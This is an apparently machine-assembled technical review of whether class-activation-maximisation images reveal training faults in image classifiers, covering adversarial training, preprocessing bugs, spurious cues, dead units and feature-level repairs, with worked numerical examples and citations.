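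Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, compared ResNet18 with PFNet18, a version that has 16 fixed edge filters and learns only how to combine their outputs. This leaves PFNet18 with 13% of ResNet18's weights. PFNet18 was more accurate than ResNet18 on Caltech101, a collection of 101 kinds of object (65.60% to 57.19%), and on a set of 102 kinds of flower (80.66% to 73.40%).

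PFNet18's images looked more convincing than ResNet18's on both datasets. For Caltech101, they showed a cougar's face with two eyes and ears, and a motorbike with two wheels, a saddle and a handlebar. ResNet18's images consisted more of textures. This agrees with the idea that better networks give clearer images, but Linse and colleagues picked the images by hand and showed them only for datasets on which PFNet18 was more accurate. ResNet18 was more accurate on a set of bird species (58.51% against 53.00%), and images for those classes would have been a useful test.

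The edge filters are another possible explanation. They do not respond to areas of uniform brightness, and Linse and colleagues expected this to steer the network towards edges and shapes. PFNet18 might therefore give clearer outlines even without being more accurate. One variant of PFNet18 lost fine detail when shrinking its internal images and reached only 72.40% on the flowers, close to ResNet18's 73.40%. Class images from that variant could have helped to separate the effect of the filters from that of accuracy.

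### A successful network with featureless images

A network can also perform very well yet give no readable images. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could vary how many levels a network trained on. They trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged how many of each network's eight selected features made sense.

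| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The figures are averages over the two networks and, for the features, over both researchers. All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so those that trained on few levels had overfitted. Overfitting was associated with features that people found hard to interpret. At first, this seems to be what a developer using class images would hope for.

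However, the researchers judged features by looking at real game screens that activated each one strongly, and at maps of how it affected the network's estimate of success, not at images made by gradient ascent. Gradient ascent on units inside the network gave them only "featureless clouds of color", although their main network failed just one level in 200.

Hilton and colleagues tried to improve these images in several ways. They varied the random shifts, penalised extreme colours, maximised other targets and retrained the network on a version of the game with more varied graphics. They also added noise to the training images and briefly tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. None of this noticeably helped. They think the game requires little visual ability, so the network can rely on small patterns of pixels that are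 useful on real game screens but make it respond unpredictably to other images. The network works, but a developer who judged it by these images would have rejected it.

Ratings made by eye can also be unreliable. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

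### Clearer images from less accurate networks

Adversarial training provides the clearest exceptions to the rule that a better network gives a better image. Before each update of the weights, the computer looks for the small change to each photograph that raises the error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

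Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the change, whose overall size must not exceed $\epsilon$. Engstrom and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, shifts each value by about two brightness levels out of 255, which people would hardly notice.

They then ran gradient ascent on units in the layer just before the class scores, without any image prior. With standard networks, the results looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. With robust (adversarially trained) networks, the results showed recognisable features, and the same unit produced the same concept from different starting images. Random shifts and rotations improved the images from a standard VGG16, but they were still much worse than those from the robust network.

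Robust networks were nevertheless less accurate on ordinary photographs:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on adversarially altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes | 92.39% | 81.91% |

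Choosing between the two ImageNet networks by their images would mean giving up 18 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which would make sense only if resistance to adversarial changes mattered more. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast on the nine-group dataset. Standard training gave images like noise, but adversarial training gave distinct patterns, even in a form that uses less computation by searching for the harmful change in a single step.

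Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, extended this finding from hidden units to class images. Their robust ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, yet raising its class scores produced realistic pictures for 1,000 classes. Some of the realism came from the blurry starting images, which were drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to each class's photographs and so already had the class's typical colours and rough layout. Raising the class score then added the detail, without a generator or a smoothness penalty.

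They also measured the quality of their pictures and got contradictory results. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Their method scored 259.0, ahead of 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, while real training photographs scored 331.9. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of synthetic and real pictures, and lower values are better. Their method scored 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

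Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can make other classifiers overconfident too. A developer who used the Inception Score instead of judging class images by eye could therefore overrate them, because the search produces images that get confident predictions.

### Why accuracy and clarity can part company

Networks can have the same accuracy but different class images, as an example with two-pixel pictures shows. Suppose that the two pixels are equal in every realistic picture. A linear classifier with the weights (1, 1) gives a picture with the value $t$ in both pixels a score of $2t$. One with the weights (11, −9) gives it $11t - 9t$, which is also $2t$. The two classifiers therefore have the same accuracy on any validation set of realistic pictures. But the first has a smooth class image, while the second has one with a bright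 pixel beside a dark one.

Adversarial training favours the first classifier's smooth weights because a change of size $\epsilon$ in the input can shift that classifier's score by at most about $1.4\epsilon$, compared with $14.2\epsilon$ for the second. The unrealistic part of the second classifier's gradient, (10, −10), accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length but contributes nothing to accuracy on realistic pictures.

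*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers this kind of explanation for deep networks. It distinguishes changes that keep a photograph realistic from those that don't, and proves that, for very small random changes, the less a network responds to unrealistic changes relative to all changes, the smaller the unrealistic part of its gradient. Robust training reduces the response to both kinds of change, but a classifier needs to respond to some realistic changes to tell classes apart, so its response to unrealistic ones is easier to suppress.

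To test this, they trained versions of ResNet18 to resist changes to different degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it more realistic. The similarity first rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Srinivas and colleagues describe three regimes:

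| Robustness | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Unlike realistic changes |
| Intermediate | High | Most like realistic changes |
| Excessive | Falls steeply | Less like realistic changes again |

Between weak and intermediate robustness, the gradients become more meaningful to people without a matching gain in accuracy. Beyond the peak, both meaningfulness and accuracy decline. Srinivas and colleagues measured individual gradients at photographs, not finished class images, so the link to class activation maximisation is indirect. But the search uses such gradients, so a noisy class image can probably come from either an accurate network or one that training has made too insensitive.

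### Checking for overfitting directly

The keras-vis front page states that visualisations let users "assess whether the network is over/under fitting", which is a stronger claim than the one in its guide. Computing these visualisations requires the network's weights, and an owner who has the weights normally has labelled photographs as well. That owner can measure validation accuracy with one forward pass per held-out photograph. Punjabi and Katsaggelos took two and a half minutes to generate each class image in 2017, so a set for 1,000 classes would have taken them about 42 hours.

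Poor search settings can also make a network look underfitted when it isn't. The keras-vis guide warns that users may get "garbage" images, very probably because the penalties for unnatural pictures outweigh the class score. It advises setting all the penalties to zero, then gradually increasing the total variation penalty.

Developers can also look for signs of overfitting inside the network by measuring how sparse each layer's activations are, meaning roughly how few of its units are strongly active. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that sparsity in the feature-extracting layers increased shortly before the error on test images began to rise, across several architectures and training methods. Developers can plot sparsity after every epoch without having to judge images by eye.

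## How particular training faults show in the images

Overfitting and too little training both make class images worse, so a poor image doesn't show which of them caused it. Some other faults leave more specific signs, such as wrong colours or an object that doesn't belong to the class. Researchers have confirmed a few of these signs by experiment, but others are only inferred from how activation maximisation works.

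### Wrong colours, blur and cut-up pictures

Preprocessing turns a stored photograph into the numbers a network receives, with the colour channels in a fixed order. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues imagine a bug that changes this order from red, green, blue (RGB) to blue, red, green (BRG). A yellow banana pixel with the values 230, 200 and 40 then reaches the network as 40, 230 and 200. The network learns to associate these values with bananas, so the class image contains them too. The banana looks turquoise when the image is displayed as RGB.

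The bug can leave accuracy unchanged. The first layer multiplies each channel by its own weights and adds up the products, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference:

$$w_1R + w_2G + w_3B = w_3B + w_1R + w_2G$$

Any network that classifies RGB photographs can therefore be made to classify BRG photographs equally well by reordering its first-layer weights. Training from random weights does not favour either channel order. If a network starts from weights already trained on RGB photographs, however, the swap puts it at a disadvantage and might lower its accuracy. The equation also suggests that the developer can repair the network without retraining, by removing the bug and reordering the first-layer weights to match.

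Validation photographs can't reveal the bug if they pass through the same faulty preprocessing code as the training photographs. Validation accuracy then measures how well the network classifies photographs with swapped colours. The bug causes mistakes when another program, such as a phone app, supplies photographs with the colour channels in the correct order. Nguyen and colleagues think heatmaps might not expose the bug either. A heatmap shows where the evidence for a banana is, and the banana is in the same place whatever its colour.

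If preprocessing swaps the red and blue channels by mistake, a class image shows the bug only when the search optimises the preprocessed input. A banana then appears turquoise. If the model file includes the swap and the search runs through it, the banana appears yellow as usual, and the swap then turns it turquoise inside the model. The choice of class matters too, because a grey dumbbell has nearly equal values in all three channels and looks the same in any order.

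Nguyen and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this bug. The evidence that it would show in class images comes from an experiment in their 2016 paper. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the usual ImageNet classes and half were altered versions of them:

| Alteration to the photographs | Class images for the altered classes |
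|---|---|
| Cut into quarters and rejoined in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Colour channels in BRG order | Objects in BRG colours |
| Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | Soft objects without fine detail |

The images for the unaltered classes often had natural colours, sharp textures and a coherent structure. The same generator, trained on normal photographs, produced all the images, so the alterations must have come from the networks.

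However, these networks differ from one trained with a bug, because they had to tell an ordinary banana from an altered one and could use the alteration itself as evidence. A network has no such distinction to learn when a bug affects every photograph. The difference should matter little for colour, because the network still needs the swapped values to recognise a banana, but it could matter more for blur.

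A network trained only on blurred photographs could produce a noisy class image instead of a soft one, unless an image prior removes the noise. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on pictures in which blurring has made two neighbouring pixels equal, and the random starting weights for those pixels are 0.3 and −0.2. Each training step adds a combination of training pictures to the weights, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference stays at 0.5. The class image keeps this random difference as fine noise.

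A blurry image is also ambiguous, because too little training or too strong a smoothing penalty can cause it, as can blurred training photographs. In the 2016 experiment, the images for the unaltered classes were sharp, which ruled out the first two causes. A developer whose training photographs are all blurred has no unaltered classes in the network to compare against.

A much easier way to check for preprocessing faults is to display a few training photographs exactly as they enter the network. An error that turns bananas turquoise, for example, would be obvious. Class images are more useful to someone who has received a trained network without its preprocessing code and needs to find out what kind of input it expects.

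### Objects that do not belong to the class

A spurious cue appears in a class image because it helps separate that class from the others. Suppose an arm appears in 90% of dumbbell photographs but in only 10% of photographs across all classes. In a linear classifier with "arm" as one of its inputs, the first training step raises the arm's weight for "dumbbell" in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If arms appeared in 90% of the photographs in every class, the difference would be zero and the weight would not change. So a cue can be very common in the training photographs and still be missing from the class image.

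The images of dumbbells with arms fit this account. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that visualisation can help correct such "training mishaps", but they did not report retraining the network or testing it on dumbbells without arms.

The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes similar images from Inception-V3. The class images for "nail", "hammer" and "screw" contain parts that look like fingers, hands or arms, and the image for "plate" contains cutlery and glasses. The images for "llama" and "zebra" contain fences, which the thesis attributes to photographs taken at zoos. A few real photographs of llamas behind fences support this explanation, but they don't show how much the network depends on the fence. Measuring that would require removing the fence from a photograph and seeing how far the llama score falls.

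Nguyen and colleagues did run such a removal test, on a network that writes captions. They searched for images that would make it produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed trees and branches but no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, and its caption still mentioned a bird.

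The removal test confirms that the fault exists but does not show where it is. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the bias could be in the part of the network that processes images or in the part that produces language. The image part may respond to branches as if they were birds, or the language part may have learned that a sentence about a branch usually mentions a bird. A developer would need to know which part is biased before choosing a repair. More photographs of bare branches would help in both cases, but only if their captions described the branches and did not mention birds.

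The image prior can hide a spurious cue. *Diffexplainer* reports that maximising CaffeNet's "bee" class led the search towards flowers, and suggests that the network associates bees with flowers. The 2016 generator method kept producing images of bees for the same class. The paper argues that this method's images reflect the photographs its generator learned from and may conceal such biases. Testing CaffeNet on photographs of flowers without bees would directly check whether it has this bias.

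Once a developer suspects a particular cue, they can measure how much the network depends on it and then try to train it out. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes both steps for a network that had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. The fault was deliberate, and class images played no part in finding it. The measure is the share of predictions that change when the patch is added to a photograph:

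$$S_{\text{shortcut}} = \Pr\left[f(x,\text{patch}) \neq f(x,\text{clean})\right]$$

On 9,000 test images of other objects, this share was 0.335, against 0.012 for a network trained without the fault. After further training on counterexamples, including correctly labelled images of other objects with the patch, the share fell to about 0.101 and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The dumbbell network could be treated similarly, by measuring how often adding or removing an arm changes the prediction, then training on dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells.

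Finding faults this way depends on someone recognising that an object is out of place. Most people know that a fence is not part of a llama, but chest X-rays are harder to judge. The 2025 thesis also trained VGG16 to tell male from female patients by their X-rays. Accuracy was 79.79% when only the last layer was trained and 95.81% when the whole network was. The class images became more abstract as accuracy rose and did not reveal which parts of the X-rays indicated the patients' sex, so they could have contained a spurious cue that nobody noticed.

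### A video network that ignores the order of frames

A class image can also lack something that the training data contained. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues examined a network that classified videos into 101 human activities. A convolutional network processed each frame and fed into a recurrent network, which can carry information from one frame to the next. For each activity, they synthesised a 160-frame video, the same length as the training videos.

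The synthetic frames looked like separate moments of an activity, such as a basketball game, rather than a smooth sequence. Nguyen and colleagues then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's classifications hardly changed. The network had learned to recognise the activities without using the order of events.

The jumpy videos are what gradient ascent should produce for such a network. Suppose the score for a video is the average of the scores for its $T$ frames, and each frame's score depends on that frame alone:

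$$S_c(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_c(x_t)$$

Shuffling the frames does not change this average. The gradient for one frame does not depend on any other frame, so the search improves each frame separately. If the frames start from different random noise, nothing makes neighbouring frames match.

The shuffling test was still necessary, because even a network that makes some use of frame order might produce jumpy videos if the search doesn't favour smooth motion. A prior that favours smooth motion could also make the videos look natural even if the network didn't use frame order.

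Whether this counts as a fault depends on the task. A single frame may be enough to recognise a basketball game, but not to tell whether someone is opening or closing a door. Nguyen and colleagues suggested retraining the network to use the order of frames, but did not try it.

### Dead units and saturated outputs

With the faults described so far, the search succeeds and the picture contains something odd. A failure during training can instead stop the search from working. The three-pixel network from the section on gradient ascent shows this after one change, a bias of −2 on both hidden units:

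$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3 - 2), \quad A = 2h_1 - h_2, \quad B = h_2$$

Suppose pixel values in realistic pictures run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The difference between two pixels is then at most 1, so the input to each hidden unit is at most −1. Both units output zero for every picture, so they are dead. The scores for A and B are always 0, the gradient is always (0, 0, 0), and the class image is identical to the starting image.

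One oversized training update could lower the biases this far, and ordinary training could not reverse the change because the ReLU also passes no gradient back to the unit's own weights and bias.

The network without the biases gives a zero gradient only when brightness in the starting image increases from left to right. Three random pixel values have a 1 in 6 chance of falling in that order, so ten random starts would all give a zero first gradient only about once in 60 million attempts. The network with dead units gives ten zeros every time, so ten zeros in a row are strong evidence of a fault in the network.

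This evidence is weaker for a real network. Linse and colleagues showed that an ordinary ReLU network can block the search from many starting images. A unit deep in a network may be inactive for all kinds of random noise and still respond to photographs, so it would look dead in every restart although it works normally.

Restarts also miss most dead units, because the gradient vanishes from every start only when dead units block all the routes from the pixels to the class score. If only $h_1$ has the bias of −2, the score for A becomes $-h_2$. From (0.2, 0.1, 0), the search raises the score from −0.1 to 0 in one step and stops, leaving only a faint version of the bright-dark edge that normally defines the class. But in a large network with thousands of hidden units, the class image may look ordinary if only a few of them are dead.

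Activation statistics are a more direct test for dead units. The developer runs, say, 1,000 varied photographs through the network and counts how many activate each unit, meaning that its output is above zero. In a convolutional layer, the output only has to be above zero somewhere in the photograph. A unit that normally responds to 1% of photographs has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of responding to none of the 1,000, so a count of zero is good evidence that a unit is dead or very rarely active.

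Collecting these statistics takes 1,000 forward passes and covers every unit in the network. Checking the first gradient of each unit from ten starting images would take 40,960 backward passes for a single layer of 4,096 units. The statistics also use real photographs, so they avoid the problem of units that respond to photographs but not to noise.

ProxyGrad makes this fault harder to see because it lets units pass back a weak gradient when they are off. With a backward slope of 0.1, it would move the picture in the dead network along (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) until the pixels reached the limits of their range at (1, 0, 1). The final picture has a bright pixel beside a dark one, as it would in a healthy network, but A is still 0. The developer would have to check the score to notice that the network had never responded.

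Saturation can cause a similar failure. Some networks use a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but only 0.000045 at $z = 10$. If a developer forgets to divide the pixel values by 255, a value of $z$ that should be 2 may become 510. The slope there is so small that it rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The unit then passes back no gradient, even though its output is 1. Activation statistics would show its output stuck near 1 for almost every photograph.

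If only the output is saturated, the developer can maximise $z$ directly, as tf-keras-vis does by replacing softmax with a linear function. The developer can also rescale the gradient. *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Chollet, 2016) divides it by its typical size plus 0.00001. A gradient with a typical size of 0.0001 grows to about 0.9, but a gradient of exactly zero stays at zero. Rescaling can therefore help when mild saturation has slowed the search, but not when dead units have stopped it.

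The score shows whether the search failed or only produced the usual noise. Chollet's picture for the "sea snake" output of a working VGG16 looked nothing like a sea snake, but the network classified it as one with 99.9% confidence. When dead units cause the search to fail, the score doesn't rise.

### From a class to a feature and a repair

A suspicious class image does not show which part of the network to change. The last layer offers a way to find out, because it calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$ that it receives:

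$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j + b_c$$

For any photograph, activation $j$ adds $w_{cj}a_j$ to the score. A developer can list the activations that contribute most to the "dumbbell" score, use activation maximisation to make a picture for each, and look for one that shows an arm.

A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, though. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) gives the example of a unit near the end of ResNet18 that responds to long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces. Weakening such a unit to remove its response to one of these would also affect its response to the others.

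*SALVE* learns a new set of features before drawing them. Its main experiments use a ResNet18 trained further on ten ImageNet classes. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the network's 512 final activations from a set of features, with a penalty that encourages using only a few at a time. For each class, the method ranks the features by their average activation and uses activation maximisation to draw the strongest. The drawing for the main "golf ball" feature begins as noise, develops circles and ends with the texture of golf balls. Heatmaps on real photographs then show where the feature occurs.

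To suppress a feature, the developer changes the last layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1-\alpha\lvert c_j\rvert)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting activation $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to that activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $c_j$ is 0.5, an $\alpha$ of 1 halves the weight and an $\alpha$ of 2 reduces it to zero. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature instead.

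Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. A second feature responded to towers and to some old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network also recognises churches by other features, such as stained glass. Strengthening the tower feature raised accuracy on petrol pumps.

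These results show that a developer can trace a class to a feature and change how much the network relies on it. They don't show that this can repair a training fault, since the church experiment removed a correct ability from a working network. The method also changes only how the last layer combines features. If the dumbbell network had never learned to recognise the metal without the arm, suppressing the arm would leave it with few features for identifying dumbbells, and it would need new training photographs.

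Ju and colleagues come closer to a full repair, but they start from the network's mistakes instead of a class image. For each misclassified photograph, they calculate a small change to the final activations that would produce the correct label. This identifies the units most responsible for the errors. They then synthesise an image that activates one of these units and the class score together, using CLIP to steer it towards the class name. A person looks at the images and picks the units that seem unrelated to the class. Ju and colleagues then retrain the last layer on the original data with a penalty that reduces the influence of those units on the class.

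In a network trained on 102 kinds of flower, one of the chosen units responded to features such as a watermark in photographs of sweet peas. Nobody had planted this cue. The table compares accuracy before and after the repair with the best result that Ju and colleagues report for a method that uses no synthetic images:

| Dataset | Accuracy measured on | Before | After | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
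| Flowers102 | Worst class | 33.33% | 58.33% | 33.33% |
| Food101 | Worst class | 43.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 66.04% | 68.38% | 83.64% |

Average accuracy on the flowers fell only slightly, from 84.66% to 84.26%. But the flower classes have between 40 and 258 photographs each, so the gain was measured on a small number of test pictures. The watermark may also account for only part of the gain, because Ju and colleagues changed three units at once.

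CLIP can mislead the person who picks the units. When the prompt for a brass instrument included the synonym "trump", the resulting image sometimes contained Donald Trump's face. Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by masking the parts of the image that do not activate the unit.

Waterbirds is a deliberately biased dataset in which 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and 95% of those of landbirds have land. Ju and colleagues looked at images for 30 of the network's 2,048 final units and chose six that seemed to show water or forest. Choosing the version of the repaired network with the highest accuracy on its worse class raised worst-group accuracy to 72.43%. The method that reached 83.64% used an additional set of pictures of known concepts.

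In 2025, Carnemolla and colleagues also used Waterbirds, along with a dataset of celebrity faces, to test whether DEXTER's synthetic images can help find and reduce bias. DEXTER leaves less interpretation to the developer because a model that processes both images and text examines the pictures for each class and writes a report on the apparent biases.

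## When a difference between images shows a difference between networks

A developer who trains two versions of a classifier, and gets worse class images from one of them, may conclude that its training went wrong. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The search suits both networks equally well.
2. Each image is typical of what the search finds in that network, and not the result of one lucky or unlucky run.
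3. The image raises the class score by the same internal route as real photographs of the class.
4. The difference between the images comes from a fault, and not from a harmless cause such as the random numbers used in training.

A developer can repeat the search and do a lot to make it fair and rule out harmless causes. The internal route is harder to control, and most of the evidence on it is unfavourable.

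### A search can suit one network better than another

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used one generator to draw class images for three ImageNet networks. The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the features of one of them, CaffeNet, and CaffeNet got the best images. The images were worse for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and for ResNet-50, which has 50 and resembles CaffeNet least. Yet both are more accurate than CaffeNet, so a developer who judged the three networks by their images would have preferred the least accurate one. The correct class is among GoogLeNet's five highest-scoring classes for 88.9% of photographs, and among ResNet-50's for 93.3%.

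Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The generator may work less well the more an architecture differs from CaffeNet's, or the gradient may degrade as it passes back through more layers. Neither problem would be a fault in the network's training.

The choice of settings can also favour one network. Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-looking images, which works for showing what a network has learned but is a problem when comparing networks. Settings tuned on one network may not suit the other, while tuning them separately for each can hide a real difference. Suppose a randomly chosen setting has a 50% chance of giving a readable image for a sound network, but only a 10% chance for a faulty one. If the developer tries 30 random settings on each network and keeps the best image, the faulty network has a 96% chance of producing a readable one, almost the same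 as the sound network.

The same settings can produce different images from two networks that make the same decisions. Doubling all of a network's class scores doesn't change which score is highest, but it doubles the gradient. For a linear classifier with a squared penalty on the image, this doubles the contrast of the class image. Training can also scale up the scores. *Probing the Probes* notes that once a linear classifier separates its training examples perfectly, further training without a penalty on the weights makes the weights grow without limit. An overfitted network's scores might grow for the same reason, and its images would then look harsher regardless of what it had learned. Dividing the score's gradient by its length before subtracting the penalty's gradient removes this effect.

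In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list two obstacles to comparing networks as open problems. The prior may favour one network or dataset, and different architectures, especially ones of different depths, often need different settings. These problems are smaller when the networks share an architecture and similar training pictures, as two versions of one developer's classifier usually do, and worst when the suspected fault is in the architecture itself.

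### One run per network is too few

Searches from different random starts often give similar images, but not always. If 80% of searches on each of two equally good networks give a readable image, a developer who compares one image from each will find that only one is readable in 32% of comparisons, and could wrongly conclude that the networks differ.

Repeating the search makes a comparison between networks much more reliable. Suppose a search gives a readable image 80% of the time on a sound network and 40% of the time on a faulty one. With one image from each network, the faulty one looks worse in 48% of comparisons, better in 8% and no different in the rest. With ten images from each, the sound network has more readable images about 96% of the time. The developer has to count all ten from each network, since picking the best one brings back the problem of tuning.

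Running more searches does not help when a class has several distinct appearances. The 2019 survey mentions a CaffeNet unit that responded to both human and lion faces. If searches on one network kept producing human faces and searches on another kept producing lion faces, a developer might think the networks had learned different things, even though both networks responded to both kinds of face.

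A quick way to check whether different images reflect different networks is to run each image through the other network. If both networks give both images high scores, the searches probably just found different peaks. A low score is harder to interpret, because even networks with the same architecture and training data often score synthetic images differently.

### Class images and photographs take different routes

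A class image is supposed to show how a network recognises real photographs. If it does, an image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet.

They recorded the activations in each layer for photographs and for class images made with random shifts, rotations and resizing. To compare two pictures, they ranked each picture's activations in a layer from lowest to highest and measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, $r$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten random classes, ten class images for each and a sample of the pairs.

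Two reference values make the results easier to read. One is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$, and the other is the average between photographs of different classes, $r_{\text{diff}}$. If $r_{\text{image}}$ is the average correlation between class images and photographs of the same class, the normalised similarity is

$$\frac{r_{\text{image}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

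A value of 1 means the network processes a cat image as it would a cat photograph, and 0 means the image has no more in common with cat photographs than a pizza photograph does.

The value was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a mismatch in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that other researchers associate with parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

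Geirhos and colleagues checked whether class images fail the test simply because they are unlike the training photographs. They calculated new reference values from ImageNet-V2, which has newer photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which has photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Even in NINCO, two photographs of the same kind of thing had much more similar activations than a class image and a matching photograph, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although class images may differ more from the training photographs than anything in NINCO does.

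Another objection is that the comparison depends on where features appear. The largest layer in Inception-V1 has 802,816 activations, one for each feature at each place in the picture, so a class image with cats' eyes scattered all over it could rank as unlike a cat photograph even if it activated the right detectors. The reference values partly allow for this, because two cat photographs also have eyes in different places. Averaging each feature over the whole picture before comparing would remove the effect of position.

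Passing the test would not make an image trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic class image of a cow on grass would activate the network much as those photographs do, but would not show that the unit ignores the cow.

Class images can mislead a developer comparing two networks if they differ because of responses that photographs never trigger. The two-pixel classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (11, −9) are an extreme case, since they had different class images but the same accuracy.

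### What the highest point reveals about other pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even a perfect search has limits. Suppose a user knows which picture gets a network's highest score, which gets its lowest, and what those two scores are. The user then has to predict the score $f(x)$ of some other picture. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

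According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the two extremes can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every network and every such rule, there is another network with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

Two networks with a single pixel show why. The pixel value $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f(x) = 0.1x + 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9), \qquad g(x) = 1 - f(1-x)$$

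Both networks give black their lowest score, 0, and white their highest, 1, so both class images are white. But mid-grey, at $x = 0.5$, scores 0.05 in the first network and 0.95 in the second. Whatever score the user predicts for grey will be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them.

The theorem still holds if the user knows that the score only rises as pixels get brighter. Knowing that the function is linear is generally not enough either, if it has more than one input. The earlier result, that a linear classifier's class image displays all its weights, depended on the squared penalty. Without the penalty, the search pushes every pixel to black or white, so the result shows only the sign of each weight.

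Two networks can produce identical class images without being equally good. If their images differ, the networks must score some inputs differently, provided that each search found the only image that maximises the class score. Those inputs may all be images unlike any real photograph.

One reply to the theorem is that it describes the worst case, which trained networks may not reach. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could produce, but they leave open how often it does. The proof covers trained networks only in the loose sense that it allows any network that would best fit some conceivable dataset, so we can conclude little from it about networks trained on photographs.

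A second reply is that in some experiments people used such images to predict a unit's responses better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit a given network. Geirhos and colleagues object that nobody can tell beforehand whether it will suit that network.

They advise using these images to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it, and looking at real pictures as well. A developer following this advice could still use class images to decide what to test. *Probing the Probes* cites the finding about different routes but reports that activation maximisation consistently revealed spurious cues. Anyone who can change a network's weights can also make its class images misleading while barely affecting its accuracy.

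### Differences without a fault

Even a fair and faithful comparison may reveal a difference that isn't caused by a fault. Training normally starts with random weights and goes through the photographs in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate without being the same. The 2014 experiments with fooling images showed that starting weights affect how networks respond to synthetic pictures, but they did not show how much the networks' class images would differ. The number of classes changed the images in ShapeShop, and adversarial training also changes them, but neither change indicates a fault.

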